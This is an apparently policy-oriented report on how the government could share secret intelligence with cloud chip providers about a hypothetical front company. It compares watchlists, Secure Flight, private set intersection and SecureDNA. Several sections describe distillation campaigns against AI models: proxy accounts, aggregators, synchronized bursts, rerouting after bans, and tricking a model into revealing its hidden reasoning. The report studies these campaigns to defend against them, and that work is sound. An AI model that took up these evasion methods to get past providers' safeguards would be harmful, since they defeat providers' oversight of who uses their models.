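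Companies can ask the government questions through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which CISA launched in August 2021 after Congress had called for an office for joint cyber planning. The three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, were among the first members. Members exchange warnings with government analysts in shared chat channels, help with advisories and plan for major incidents. When researchers disclosed a severe flaw in the widely used Log4j software in December 2021, members used the collaborative to compare what they were seeing.

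In January 2025, the JCDC published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, developed with AI companies and others through two exercises. The playbook explains what companies can report about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them, and how CISA will handle the reports. A customer who pays for chips and trains a model on them has not attacked anything, so a provider would have no incident to report. The people a provider sends to the JCDC are also probably network defenders with no experience reviewing sales contracts. Officials could invite screening staff to a separate group under the same rules, if CISA still has enough people to run one after its staff cuts.

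President Trump ordered a newer channel on June 2, 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the order gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House launched it on July 14, about twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle. It is meant to collect reports of software flaws from government and industry, decide which are most urgent and coordinate repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs.

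Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but thought it could help organizations decide what to fix first. Gold Eagle could not do much about Firm X, which does not need a software flaw. In October, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was absent from the government's latest AI security project. If the White House keeps creating new bodies without CISA, a provider may have trouble working out which office to call about a suspicious customer.

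### Whether a front company is a "cyber threat"

The main law behind these exchanges is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015). In section 103, Congress told the Director of National Intelligence and three departments to write procedures for sharing threat information with companies. The procedures had to cover classified indicators for companies with cleared staff, information that agencies could declassify, and information that was never classified. The act also gives companies some protection from antitrust claims and other lawsuits when they share indicators under its terms. As of May 2026, these provisions were due to expire on September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service.

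Much of the act depends on the term "cyber threat indicator". Congress defined it as information needed to describe or identify any item on a list that includes malicious reconnaissance, ways of defeating a security control, security vulnerabilities, the harm from an incident and, as a catch-all, "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat". A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it.

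The name of a hacker's front company could qualify, because if the company rents servers to attack a hospital, its identity is an attribute of the threat. Firm X, by contrast, would pay for its chips, train a model and leave the provider's systems unharmed. Its name falls outside the catch-all, which covers only attributes of something that is already a cybersecurity threat.

An official could still argue that the act applies because Firm X lied to get its account and so has no valid authorization, but the definition also requires an effort to harm a system or its data, and lying about who will receive a model does not harm the cluster. The argument would be stronger if the intercept showed that the laboratory wanted a model for hacking, because training the model would then be an action on an information system that "may result" in attacks on others. That reading is possible, but few company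 lawyers would want to rely on it.

Distillation is harder to classify. Someone who tricks a model into revealing its hidden reasoning may be defeating a security control to get confidential information. But Congress excluded actions that solely violate a consumer term of service or license agreement. That exclusion may cover someone who buys ordinary subscriptions and asks far too many questions.

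An agency can still send an unclassified warning about Firm X even if the act doesn't cover the warning, because the government has other authority to speak to companies. But if a provider then refuses Firm X and tells three rivals why, it can't count on the act to protect it from an antitrust claim or a suit by Firm X. The cautious choice is to refuse Firm X and say nothing, which leaves the next provider to screen the firm from scratch.

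The provider may also be less free to ignore the warning. CISA 2015 creates no duty to act on an indicator, but a credible warning about Firm X could count as "knowledge" under the November 2026 chip rule.

Congress could widen the definition. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act does not specifically address AI and that some observers want broader definitions in any renewal. It also raises the option of requiring some companies, such as cloud providers, to share threat information. Congress would need to add only a few words to cover customers who hide their owners to get controlled chips, but a law about protecting computers would then also affect who may use them. Privacy groups could reasonably object, because the act requires the removal of personal information unrelated to a threat, and the directors' names and birth dates are among the most useful details in a warning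 about a front company.

### From NSTM-4 to a public advisory

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent agency heads a memorandum on distillation (NSTM-4). He accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of using proxy accounts to copy American models on an industrial scale. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, he said the administration planned to share intelligence on these campaigns, including their tactics, with American AI companies. Defense One (2026) noted that the memorandum did not name any of the companies responsible.

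On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the names in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory numbered AA26-251A and marked TLP:CLEAR. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since at least late 2024. They also listed the American models that each company had targeted and the skills it had tried to copy. Anthropic had already publicly accused four of the six companies.

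The advisory also shows how much a reader has to take on trust. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that they offered this as an inference, with no direct evidence of state direction. The agencies also placed DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of targets includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, in August and September 2025. A cleared employee in a briefing could have asked whether the agencies had merged several campaigns into one sentence or somebody had made a mistake.

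According to the agencies, the Chinese companies sent their questions through the American developers' own interfaces, remote cloud providers, and aggregators that offer many models through one account and automatically disguise details about the user. They also used "transfer stations", a gray market of proxies that hide which country a question comes from. If a developer blocked one route, software switched the traffic to another.

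NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American AI companies look for suspicious accounts and behavior, subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share intelligence across model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators. In its announcement, which appears in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the NSA also suggested that cloud and infrastructure providers work together on defense.

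### What a screening team could do with it

A screening team could add the six names to its list in a few minutes but would probably catch very little. The agencies gave registered names, such as Beijing Moonshot Technology Co., Ltd., and a company hiding its traffic will not open an account under its registered name. Lawfare describes intermediaries who make fake identity documents to get past customer checks. If the fake documents fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the checks in person.

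Even if one of the six applied honestly, the team would still have to decide whether to accept it, because an advisory does not prohibit anyone from doing business with the companies it names. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, a bill described in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, would create a public list of entities responsible for such campaigns and authorize sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill the day before Kratsios signed his memorandum. Sanctions would give screening teams a rule to apply, though still only to the names on the list.

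The advice on suspicious accounts is more useful. SecureWorld describes one warning sign that a provider can look for at sign-up, a group of accounts with similar registration and payment details. Most of the others appear only after the customer starts using the service. CyberInsider lists new accounts that hit their usage limits immediately, automated activity around the clock, accounts shared across several internet addresses, and business-scale traffic from consumer subscriptions. A cloud provider that sells access to models could use all of these signs.

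Some of the same signs would mislead a provider that only rents out chips. A customer who rents 4,000 chips to train a model wants to use all of them from the first day and run them all night, because idle chips waste money.

The advice to alter answers has no good equivalent in chip rental. A provider that secretly slowed a customer's chips would probably break its contract. The recommendation is debatable even for companies that serve models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objected that an ordinary customer who was wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way to know.

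Sharing intelligence between companies would help with both distillers and front companies, which can spread their business over several providers. But SecureWorld pointed out that the agencies did not say who should organize the sharing or what legal protection companies would have. Given the doubts about whether CISA 2015 covers distillation, many companies will want to know how they are protected before they send customer data to a competitor.

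Unclassified warnings can be much more specific than this. Two weeks earlier, the FBI, the NSA and the military's Cyber National Mission Force had published a warning titled *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). It identifies the company behind QTFY as Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology Co. and describes the company's dealings with units of China's Ministry of State Security. It also names the company's business partners. One of them was a winning bidder or finalist for at least six projects at the National University of Defense Technology, which bought chip-design software under an alias in the Cadence case.

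About 20 of the advisory's 36 pages contain indicators, which providers can also download as files. The group ran much of its scanning from leased servers outside China, so a provider could check both its customer list and its logs. A screening team would like to have this kind of warning about Firm X.

The FBI, NSA and CNMF attributed their information to "incident response and investigative techniques". Hackers leave evidence on their victims' machines, which the victims can show to investigators, so the agencies could publish a great deal without exposing a secret source. Firm X has no such victims, and the only known evidence against it is in the laboratory's mail.

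### Lists of names without reasons

American banks have received warnings that contain little more than a name for over 20 years. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, investigators can ask the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, to find out whether banks have dealt with a suspect. The investigating agency must certify that it has credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering. FinCEN normally sends banks a batch of names every two weeks through a secure website.

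Banks then have two weeks to search for accounts from the past 12 months and certain transactions from the past six months. A bank that finds a match reports only the match, and investigators need a subpoena or other legal process to get the records. The bank must keep the request confidential, including from the customer. It doesn't have to close the account, but it may consider the request when deciding whether to open or keep one.

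A similar list for chip rentals would help because the agency didn't know which provider had Firm X's application, which made the secret briefing so awkward. The agency could list the name, and the provider with the application would respond. Small providers could take part without clearances or secure rooms. Names from unrelated investigations would help hide Firm X's, because a reader couldn't easily tell which came from an intercept. A two-week search is also practical for an order of 4,000 chips, which takes time to negotiate.

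The provider would still have to decide what to do with the customer. A bank can report a match, leave the account open and let investigators trace the money. A cloud provider that keeps serving a matched customer may be helping a military laboratory train its model. Officials would therefore need to add a rule, such as a short delay before the provider gives the customer access to any chips. The list should also include registration numbers where the government has them.

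BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, can already warn or restrict exporters without revealing its evidence. It can send an exporter a "red flag" letter about a customer who may be diverting goods, or an "is informed" letter that requires a license for particular sales. Now that some remote access to chips needs a license, BIS could presumably send cloud providers similar letters about their customers. An "is informed" letter would settle any internal dispute with sales staff, because the provider could not legally go ahead without a license.

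BIS could combine the two methods by using a confidential list to find the provider and then sending that provider a letter. The screening team would have a reason to stop the order and the lawyers would have a document for the file, although neither would see the intercept. But the agency that collected the intercept would first have to let compliance staff at every provider on the distribution list see the name. A leak can spoil a case for investigators who use section 314(a). Here it could end the agency's access to the laboratory's mail, so the agency may well refuse.

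## Keeping the secret list in government and matching customers there

Officials could avoid putting Firm X's name on a list that every provider can read by having providers send a government office the details of customers who place large orders. Cleared staff there would compare those details with the secret list and send back a short answer, such as "proceed" or "hold".

### What the government gains by keeping the list

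The list could then include names that are too sensitive to share. Only the matching staff would see it, and the office would send out only an answer about each customer. The agency could add Firm X the day it translated the message.

A match would also tell the agency which provider Firm X has approached, which the intercept did not reveal. Nobody at the provider would need a clearance, so a company with 40 employees could use the service as easily as Amazon could. The head of security would no longer have to keep a secret from her colleagues. She could truthfully tell the sales manager that the government had put the order on hold and that she didn't know why.

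If refusing an order would put the intercept at risk, officials could let the order through while the agency monitored it, and the provider would fill it in good faith. The laboratory would have its chips in the meantime, which is a serious drawback. But the officials making that decision would have read the whole report, which a provider's lawyers would not have seen.

The United States has some experience with this approach, because it moved the checking of airline passengers from companies to government for similar reasons.

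### How airlines used to check passengers

Airlines began comparing passengers' names with government lists in the early 1990s. The FBI compiled the lists and the Federal Aviation Administration distributed them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took charge of the process, but the airlines still did the matching. They had to keep people on the No Fly List off their planes and send people on the Selectee List for extra searches. TSA generally posted new lists every day on a secure website, and each airline downloaded them.

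The 9/11 Commission (2004) found that the lists omitted some suspects who belonged on them, because airlines did the checking and officials worried about sharing intelligence with private firms and foreign countries. The commission recommended that TSA do the matching itself, using the government's larger set of watchlists, and that airlines supply the passenger information.

The airlines also checked names inconsistently. For *Aviation Security* (2008), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, interviewed 14 airlines that had carried about 70 percent of domestic passengers in 2005. TSA expected them to catch names similar to those on the lists, but until April 2008 it didn't specify which variations to check. Some airlines compared only exact names. If a listed John Robert Smith booked as Robert Smith or J.R. Smith, one airline would stop him while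 another let him board. From 2005 through 2007, TSA recorded several cases in which people on the No Fly List boarded international flights because an airline's check had failed.

TSA could have noticed the problem sooner. In fiscal year 2007, it recorded a name-matching test in only 61 of 1,145 inspections related to the watchlists.

Innocent passengers had trouble too, because anyone who shared a name with a listed person might be unable to print a boarding pass at home and have to clear up the mistake at the ticket counter. One major airline reported about 9,000 of these false matches a day, according to a Department of Homeland Security briefing (DHS 2008).

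### The move to Secure Flight

TSA started work on a government matching system in March 2003. It dropped the first design in August 2004 because of technical problems and privacy concerns, and began another, called Secure Flight. That December, Congress required the government to do the matching. TSA suspended Secure Flight in 2006 to rethink it. It took over matching for the first flights in January 2009 and finished moving domestic and foreign airlines to the system in November 2010, more than six years after the commission's report. GAO reported in 2009 that Congress had given the program about $300 million.

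TSA's final rule, *Secure Flight Program* (2008), sets out the design. An airline collects each passenger's full name, date of birth and gender, and sends them to TSA with the itinerary, normally about 72 hours before departure. TSA compares the passenger's details with the lists and tells the airline to print an ordinary boarding pass, print one marked for extra screening, or print none until the passenger has shown identification at the airport and TSA has cleared them.

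TSA's computer scores how closely each passenger's details resemble those of a listed person. It then removes people who have already proved that they are not the person on the list. Analysts review the remaining possible matches by hand and can ask the Terrorist Screening Center, which manages the government's main watchlist, for help with hard cases. The airline receives only the resulting instruction.

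DHS's *Remarks by Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff* (2008) gives the department's reasons for dividing the work this way. Airlines already tracked their passengers well because their business depended on it, while the government had the stronger interest in accurate matching. The government also had less control over the list once it sent copies to foreign airlines. Secure Flight did not eliminate that risk, since a copy of the No Fly List leaked from an American airline's server in 2023.

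### False alarms, missed matches and a longer list

Secure Flight produces few false matches. GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014) reports them for 0.0015 to 0.0026 percent of passengers in fiscal years 2012 and 2013. DHS put domestic traffic at about 2 million people a day in 2008. At that volume, there would be 30 to 52 false matches a day across all airlines, compared with 9,000 a day at one airline under the old system.

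The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the airline's covers passengers who had to go to the counter, while TSA's covers only those still wrongly matched to the No Fly or Selectee List when they reached the airport. Moving the list into government may also have contributed little to the improvement. Most of it probably came from using birth dates, which the airlines could have done themselves. In April 2008, when airlines still did the matching, DHS allowed them to store passengers' birth dates and expected this to cut that airline's false matches to about zero.

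It is harder to tell whether Secure Flight identifies more of the people on the watchlist. In 2014, GAO found that TSA did not regularly measure how many listed passengers the system missed. Before the launch, TSA tested the system on invented passengers and an invented watchlist, and it missed some matches that a contractor had identified. TSA's intelligence staff judged the risk acceptable because accepting a wider range of birth dates would have caused too many false alarms. Any screening office faces the same choice, since lowering the score required for a possible match identifies more listed people but also causes more false alarms.

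The commission's main prediction came true, but slowly. At first TSA used only the No Fly and Selectee Lists for most flights, although it could use the larger watchlist when it saw a special risk. A man's attempt to blow up a plane bound for Detroit in December 2009 persuaded officials to go further, and in 2011 TSA began to screen passengers against additional names from the larger watchlist. Keeping the matching in government made this change easier.

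Even the larger watchlist is sensitive rather than classified. It contains names, birth dates and other identifying details, and agencies keep the secret evidence elsewhere. Secure Flight therefore isn't a precedent for matching customers against a Top Secret name, which would require a more restricted computer system. A computer could automatically send "hold" to an airline's server, but in Firm X's case the agency would probably want to approve the answer first, because it would come from a single intercepted message.

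### From passengers to cloud customers

Cloud providers, like airlines, vary widely in how carefully they screen customers, and a single government check would hold them all to the same standard. A provider can also withhold chips until the government answers, as easily as an airline can withhold a boarding pass. Large orders take weeks to negotiate, so the office would have much longer than 72 hours to check those customers.

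The office would also have far fewer cases. If 50 providers each received 200 large orders a year, it would see 10,000 applications, or about 27 a day. A small staff could study every one, looking up each director in intelligence databases and noticing, for example, that Firm X's phone number had appeared in an unrelated report. This would be much more useful than comparing names, and no provider could do it alone.

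That advantage applies only to large orders. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that customers who train models are typically large and identifiable, whereas checks on customers who use finished models must handle huge numbers of small, automated requests. If a company copied an American model through thousands of cheap accounts, the office would again have to check names by computer, and the names would probably be false.

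Companies are harder to match than people because an owner can replace one company with another. A passenger on the No Fly List has one date of birth, and using another requires forged papers. If the office stops Firm X, the laboratory can register Firm Y for a small fee, with new directors and genuine documents. Chertoff acknowledged that a list of names catches "the known terrorists, not the unknown terrorists". The laboratory could create new front companies faster than agencies could discover them.

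Ownership also makes matching harder. If the intercept had mentioned the laboratory but not Firm X, the office would have to trace the link between them through investors and holding companies, because the firm's papers don't show it. Checking everyone connected with the firm would help, but the false-alarm rate per customer would be much higher than for passengers. An application with two directors, six shareholders, an investor and a bank gives the office ten names to check, some of them probably common names in another alphabet.

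The office would have to check cloud customers repeatedly because, unlike a passenger on a flight of a few hours, the user of leased chips can change partway through. During Firm X's six-month lease, the firm could change hands or let someone else use its chips, and the agencies could learn something new. Secure Flight deletes the details of non-matching passengers within seven days, but a cloud program would need to keep customer details for the length of a lease or have providers resend them every few days.

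The two systems also differ in what happens after a possible match. TSA can search a suspicious passenger and, if it finds no weapon, let them fly. A provider generally can't look at what a customer is running. Its nearest equivalent is to put the customer on hold and ask for more documents, which is a poor substitute for a search when the customer has prepared good ones.

Wrongly matched companies would need a way to appeal. Airline passengers can apply to a DHS program and receive a number that helps the system clear them on later flights. This mainly helps people whom the system has confused with someone else. If the person really is on the list, the Terrorist Screening Center decides whether they belong there. A startup could similarly show that it was not the Firm X in the intercept, perhaps by supplying its registration number. But if it was Firm X, and an analyst had listed it after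 misunderstanding the intercept, it would have to argue against evidence it could not see and might run out of money before it won.

Congress required airlines to take part in Secure Flight, but no comparable law requires cloud providers to send their customer lists to the government. If the scheme were voluntary, customers who disliked it and front companies could both go to a provider that had not joined.

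### Matching names without showing them

Honest customers could object that the government would see all their applications in order to find a few bad ones. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, can avoid this by letting two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest.

The parties first turn each name into a number with a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same name. They then disguise the numbers by raising them to secret powers and keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number. Real systems use enormous numbers, but the prime 23 is enough to show the steps.

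Suppose that Firm X is on the government's list, its name hashes to 3, and the government's secret exponent is 7. The government encodes each listed name by raising its hash to the seventh power and keeping the remainder after dividing by 23. Firm X's 3 becomes 2, because 3⁷ is 2,187, which is 2 more than a multiple of 23. Two other listed names, which hash to 9 and 13, become 4 and 9. The government gives the provider the encoded values 2, 4 and 9. To begin the exchange, the provider, which has Firm X's application, chooses 4 as its own secret exponent.

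| Step | Calculation | Remainder after division by 23 |
|---|---|---|
| The provider disguises the hash and sends the result | 3⁴ = 81 | 12 |
| The government applies its exponent and returns the result | 12⁷ = 35,831,808 | 16 |
| The provider removes its disguise with exponent 3 | 16³ = 4,096 | 2 |

The provider finds 2 on the encoded list, so Firm X is a match. Exponent 3 undoes exponent 4 because 4 times 3 is 12, and raising any number in this example to the twelfth power gives the same remainder as the number itself. Only the government's exponent is left, so the provider gets the same 2 that the government calculated for its list.

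The government has seen only the number 12, so it can't tell whose application the provider has. A different customer whose name hashes to 9 would also have produced 12 if the provider had chosen 2 as its exponent. The provider can't turn the 4 and 9 on the encoded list back into names. If it had asked about an honest customer whose name hashes to 6, it would have sent 8, received 12 and ended with 3, which is not on the list.

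With numbers this small, the provider could find the government's exponent by trying every possibility. Real systems use numbers so large that no publicly known method can find the exponent in a useful time on today's computers.

### What a match reveals, and what it misses

Even with private matching, a provider that finds Firm X's number on the list learns that the government has listed Firm X, which is the fact the agency wanted to protect. The other names remain hidden, so private matching is much better than sending every provider the whole list. Officials could hide a real match among false ones by putting a few ordinary orders on hold at random, much as TSA selects some passengers at random for extra screening. These holds would delay honest customers.

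The government must limit how many queries each provider can make. Otherwise, a dishonest employee could download a country's company register and test every name on it. If the register had 5 million entries and the government allowed each provider 1,000 queries a year, testing them all would take 5,000 years. A limit is much less useful against someone who already suspects ten companies, because ten queries would not attract attention.

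Spelling differences are a more ordinary problem, but they could cause more failures. "Firm X Ltd" and "Firm X Limited" hash to different numbers, so the provider would find no match if it used one and the government used the other. Secure Flight can score a near match and send it to an analyst. Basic private matching can't do this because neither side sees the other's entries. The government could add variants of each name to its list, as TSA does, and the two sides could agree on rules for punctuation and company suffixes.

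Registration numbers would work better, but the agency may have only a translated name, which could reasonably be spelled several ways in English. None of these fixes would help if the laboratory had already replaced Firm X with a new company.

A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, might handle imperfect matches better. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial of one by the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The institute supplied secret biology questions and Anthropic supplied its model. The test ran in under two hours without either side seeing the other's material, although Anthropic could read the code that fed in the questions.

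An enclave could compare a customer's full application with a secret list in the same way, and its program could allow for misspellings. But both sides would have to trust the enclave's hardware. An agency that hesitates to show a name to a cleared executive would probably not load that name onto a shared machine.

### SecureDNA

SecureDNA, designed by an international group of biologists and cryptographers, already screens customers' DNA orders against a secret list. It helps companies that make DNA to order avoid making parts of a dangerous virus by accident. Publishing a list of everything to avoid would help anyone who wanted to build a weapon, and customers want to keep their designs secret from competitors, so SecureDNA protects both the list and the designs.

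*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) explains the cryptography behind SecureDNA. The method is close to the exchange in the table, but it divides the secret key among several servers so that no single operator can encode a sequence alone. In the toy example, the government could split its exponent 7 into 2 and 5 and give one part to each of two servers. When the provider sent 12, the first server would return 6 and the second 18. The provider would multiply them to get 108, which leaves the same remainder as before, 16.

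SecureDNA's database server holds an encoded list of hazards. Each exchange ends by showing both the DNA maker and the server how many pieces of the order match the list, and the system is designed to reveal nothing more to either. The paper also describes a trial on 67 million base pairs (the basic unit of DNA's length) from companies in the United States, Europe and China. The system can screen orders as short as 30 base pairs.

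*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) says that the system works in almost real time. It also reports several weaknesses, none of which broke the underlying mathematics. The system could not detect whether someone had altered the database's answers inside an encrypted connection. The servers also could not be certain who was querying them, which in some circumstances would let an attacker get around the query limits that protect the list's secrecy. A cloud version would need to solve this problem before any agency trusted it with Firm X's name.

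SecureDNA shows that private screening is fast enough for a commercial business, and a few thousand cloud applications a year would be a lighter load. But companies are harder to screen than DNA. SecureDNA checks an order in many short, overlapping pieces, so a dangerous sequence has many chances to match, and changing the sequence too much may make it harmless. A front company has only a few identifying details, and it can change all of them and still be just as useful to the laboratory.

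Sanctions screening at banks may be a closer comparison. In *Privacy Preserving Cross-border Compliance*, Silence Laboratories, which sells such technology, says that a Bank for International Settlements project called Mandala uses related cryptography for sanctions checks. One bank supplies a customer's name, another party supplies a private sanctions list, and the system returns only whether the name is on the list. The company warns that simple name searches of this kind produce many false matches.

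There seems to be no detailed public proposal to screen people who rent AI chips this way. Recent proposals mostly rely on officials seeing cloud providers' records or on monitoring how customers use the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting regulators inspect providers' identity records and usage logs. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests automated monitoring that keeps logs only when it detects signs of misuse, and notes that critics consider identity checks for cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules. Neither method would identify Firm X, whose records are in order and whose chip use looks normal.

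### What the government would learn about customers

Without cryptography, a central screening office would know who was renting large amounts of computing power from every participating provider. Lawfare raised a similar concern about the identity rules that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. Those rules could have given the administration a unique view of who was training advanced AI on American clouds, and might have worried allies as well as adversaries. A French company might reasonably object to an American intelligence agency knowing that it was about to train a new model. It might then rent chips elsewhere, in which case American providers would lose business and American screening would not cover the company's computing.

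Officials could limit the damage with rules about who may see the records and how soon the office must delete them. TSA's Secure Flight program has such rules, and the agency met its deletion schedule every month in 2012 and 2013. But customers would have to trust the government to keep following the rules, and their records would be more tempting to misuse than airline passenger lists.

Private matching would protect customers much better. In the exchange with the toy numbers, the government never learns the name of any customer, whether or not it is on the list. The government would still see that a particular provider had sent a query, which might suggest that a large order had arrived. The provider could hide this by sending dummy queries on a regular schedule.

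This version may protect customers too well for the agency's purposes. Only the provider learns of a match, so the agency still would not know where Firm X had applied. The agency also could not let the order through to protect the intercept, because the provider would already know about the match.

The two sides could swap roles. The provider would encode its customer list with its own secret exponent, and the government would send a disguised version of Firm X's name. The government would learn whether Firm X was a customer, and the provider would learn nothing. This comes closer to what the agency wants, because it would find out which provider Firm X uses without revealing the firm's name outside government, and officials could decide later whether to send a warning. Customers not on the government's list would remain hidden.

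But this makes the choice of names on the list more important. Officials could add a French AI company or a critic of the administration and find out whether they were renting chips, and the provider could not detect it. A limit on queries would prevent officials from testing every company in France, but they could still test the few that interested them most. Splitting the secret exponent would not solve this if the same officials controlled both parts.

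Someone outside the agency would have to check the list itself. A judge or an inspector general with the right clearance could require a written reason for each name and hold part of the key, so the agency could not run a search without approval. For Firm X, the reason would be the intercepted message, and the agency would have to show it to one more person.

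## Relying on what providers can see themselves

The agency could also keep the intercepted message to itself and leave customer screening to the providers. This would put no source at risk and require no clearances. Supporters of this approach say little would be lost, because providers hold records that no intelligence service has, and what officials pass on is often late, vague or already known to the providers.

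### Records that no agency has

In *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry executives that advises the president, describes what each kind of company can observe. A hosting company has a customer's billing details, the IP addresses the customer logs in from and a record of any other servers the customer rents. It can usually tell which outside machines the customer's servers contact, though it rarely sees what they send. An American agency generally needs legal process to get these records.

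Providers already screen customers using information they can see themselves. Some refuse an application if the mailing address, phone number and internet address point to different places. Others train software on past fraud cases to give each new customer a trust score, or release capacity in stages as a customer earns trust. A provider could start Firm X on 500 chips instead of 4,000, but a patient front company would behave well until it got the rest.

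A company that serves an AI model can see much more, because it can read what customers type. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used its model, Claude, to find Chinese and Hong Kong intermediaries for European goods. He also had Claude write briefings for his director that openly described the plan as a way around European trade controls. Such briefings would be valuable to an intelligence service, and these were in an American company's logs. But if the manager had rented chips and run his own model on them, the cloud provider would probably have seen none of this.

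Government officials had much less to offer NSTAC. They couldn't say which kinds of abuse worried them most, and they gave the committee no indicators tied to foreign hackers. They may have had better information but preferred not to give it to a committee that publishes its reports. NSTAC also noted that agencies' goals can conflict. The FBI may prefer a hacker to stay on an American server, where it can watch and disrupt him, while the NSA may want him on a foreign one, where it can use its intelligence powers. Providers could therefore wait a long time for official advice.

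### How Anthropic traced 24,000 accounts

The best public evidence of what a company can find by itself comes from distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude's abilities. It had traced about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to them. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

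Anthropic first had to work out which accounts belonged together, and the evidence was in its own records. A single request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts stand out. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests in synchronized bursts, apparently to spread the load and avoid detection.

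Anthropic needed some outside information to find out who ran the accounts. It looked at internet addresses and metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. It says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against MiniMax's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms and confirmed Anthropic's conclusions.

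Anthropic doesn't mention any government help, and it published its findings more than six months before the NSA, CISA and FBI issued their advisory on distillation. This is good evidence that a company can identify a foreign laboratory without classified intelligence. It isn't conclusive, because a company that had received a classified tip could not have said so.

Readers also have to trust Anthropic on the attribution. It competes with the laboratories it accused, and it described its evidence without publishing the underlying records. None of the three laboratories had publicly responded when TechInformed reported the accusations. The government's advisory later named all three, which makes the findings more credible. But the agencies may have relied partly on Anthropic's data, since it said it was sharing indicators with the authorities.

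### What Anthropic missed or could not stop

MiniMax's campaign is the only one of the three that Anthropic says it detected in progress. Anthropic followed it from data collection through to the launch of MiniMax's model, so it evidently did not shut the campaign down at once. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

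By September, Anthropic had detected further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. The largest was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic had written to lawmakers about Alibaba in June, when, according to Lawfare, it counted 28.8 million exchanges from April 22 to June 5. If both figures measure the same thing, either the campaign kept growing after Anthropic had found it, with at least 122 million exchanges after June 5, or the first count missed a large part of it.

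When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Some laboratories also got Claude's answers without querying Claude themselves. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Even perfect screening of Anthropic's customers would not have found SenseTime among the people who had those conversations.

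Anthropic exposed one front company that MiniMax had set up. The company resold access to American models and had no obvious links to MiniMax. Anthropic pointed out that the company offered only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none from MiniMax. That is suspicious, but it doesn't identify the owner, and Anthropic didn't explain how it had linked the company to MiniMax.

A provider that rents out chips would have fewer clues to connect. Someone who spreads millions of requests over thousands of accounts is likely to reuse a payment card or a piece of software, but Firm X needs only one account. Anthropic's success is therefore only weak evidence that a cloud provider could identify Firm X.

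### Former intelligence officers and purchased intelligence

AI companies have hired people who used to do this work for the government. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. An FBI veteran of nearly 24 years runs OpenAI's corporate security, and a retired general who led the NSA sits on its board. Anthropic has also hired from the intelligence agencies, and its national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA.

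Most of these hires seem to have little to do with customers. The jobs at Anthropic that Constantin describes involve watching the company's own staff, because both companies worry about foreign spies on the inside. Still, a former officer who has studied procurement networks could teach a screening team a lot about how front companies operate. She could suggest asking who introduced the investor to the firm, for example, or why its engineers all left the same employer in the same month. But she can't look up Firm X, because she lost her access to current intelligence when she left the agency.

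Companies can also buy intelligence. NSTAC describes a commercial industry of engineers, linguists and analysts who track hackers and sell what they learn. Google bought one of the best-known firms, Mandiant, for $5.4 billion in 2022. Companies such as Sayari and Kharon are more useful for screening customers, because they use corporate registries and other public records to map who owns and controls a business. Strider, another American company, searches public sources for people and organizations with ties to foreign states. Cloud providers rarely say which of these services they use.

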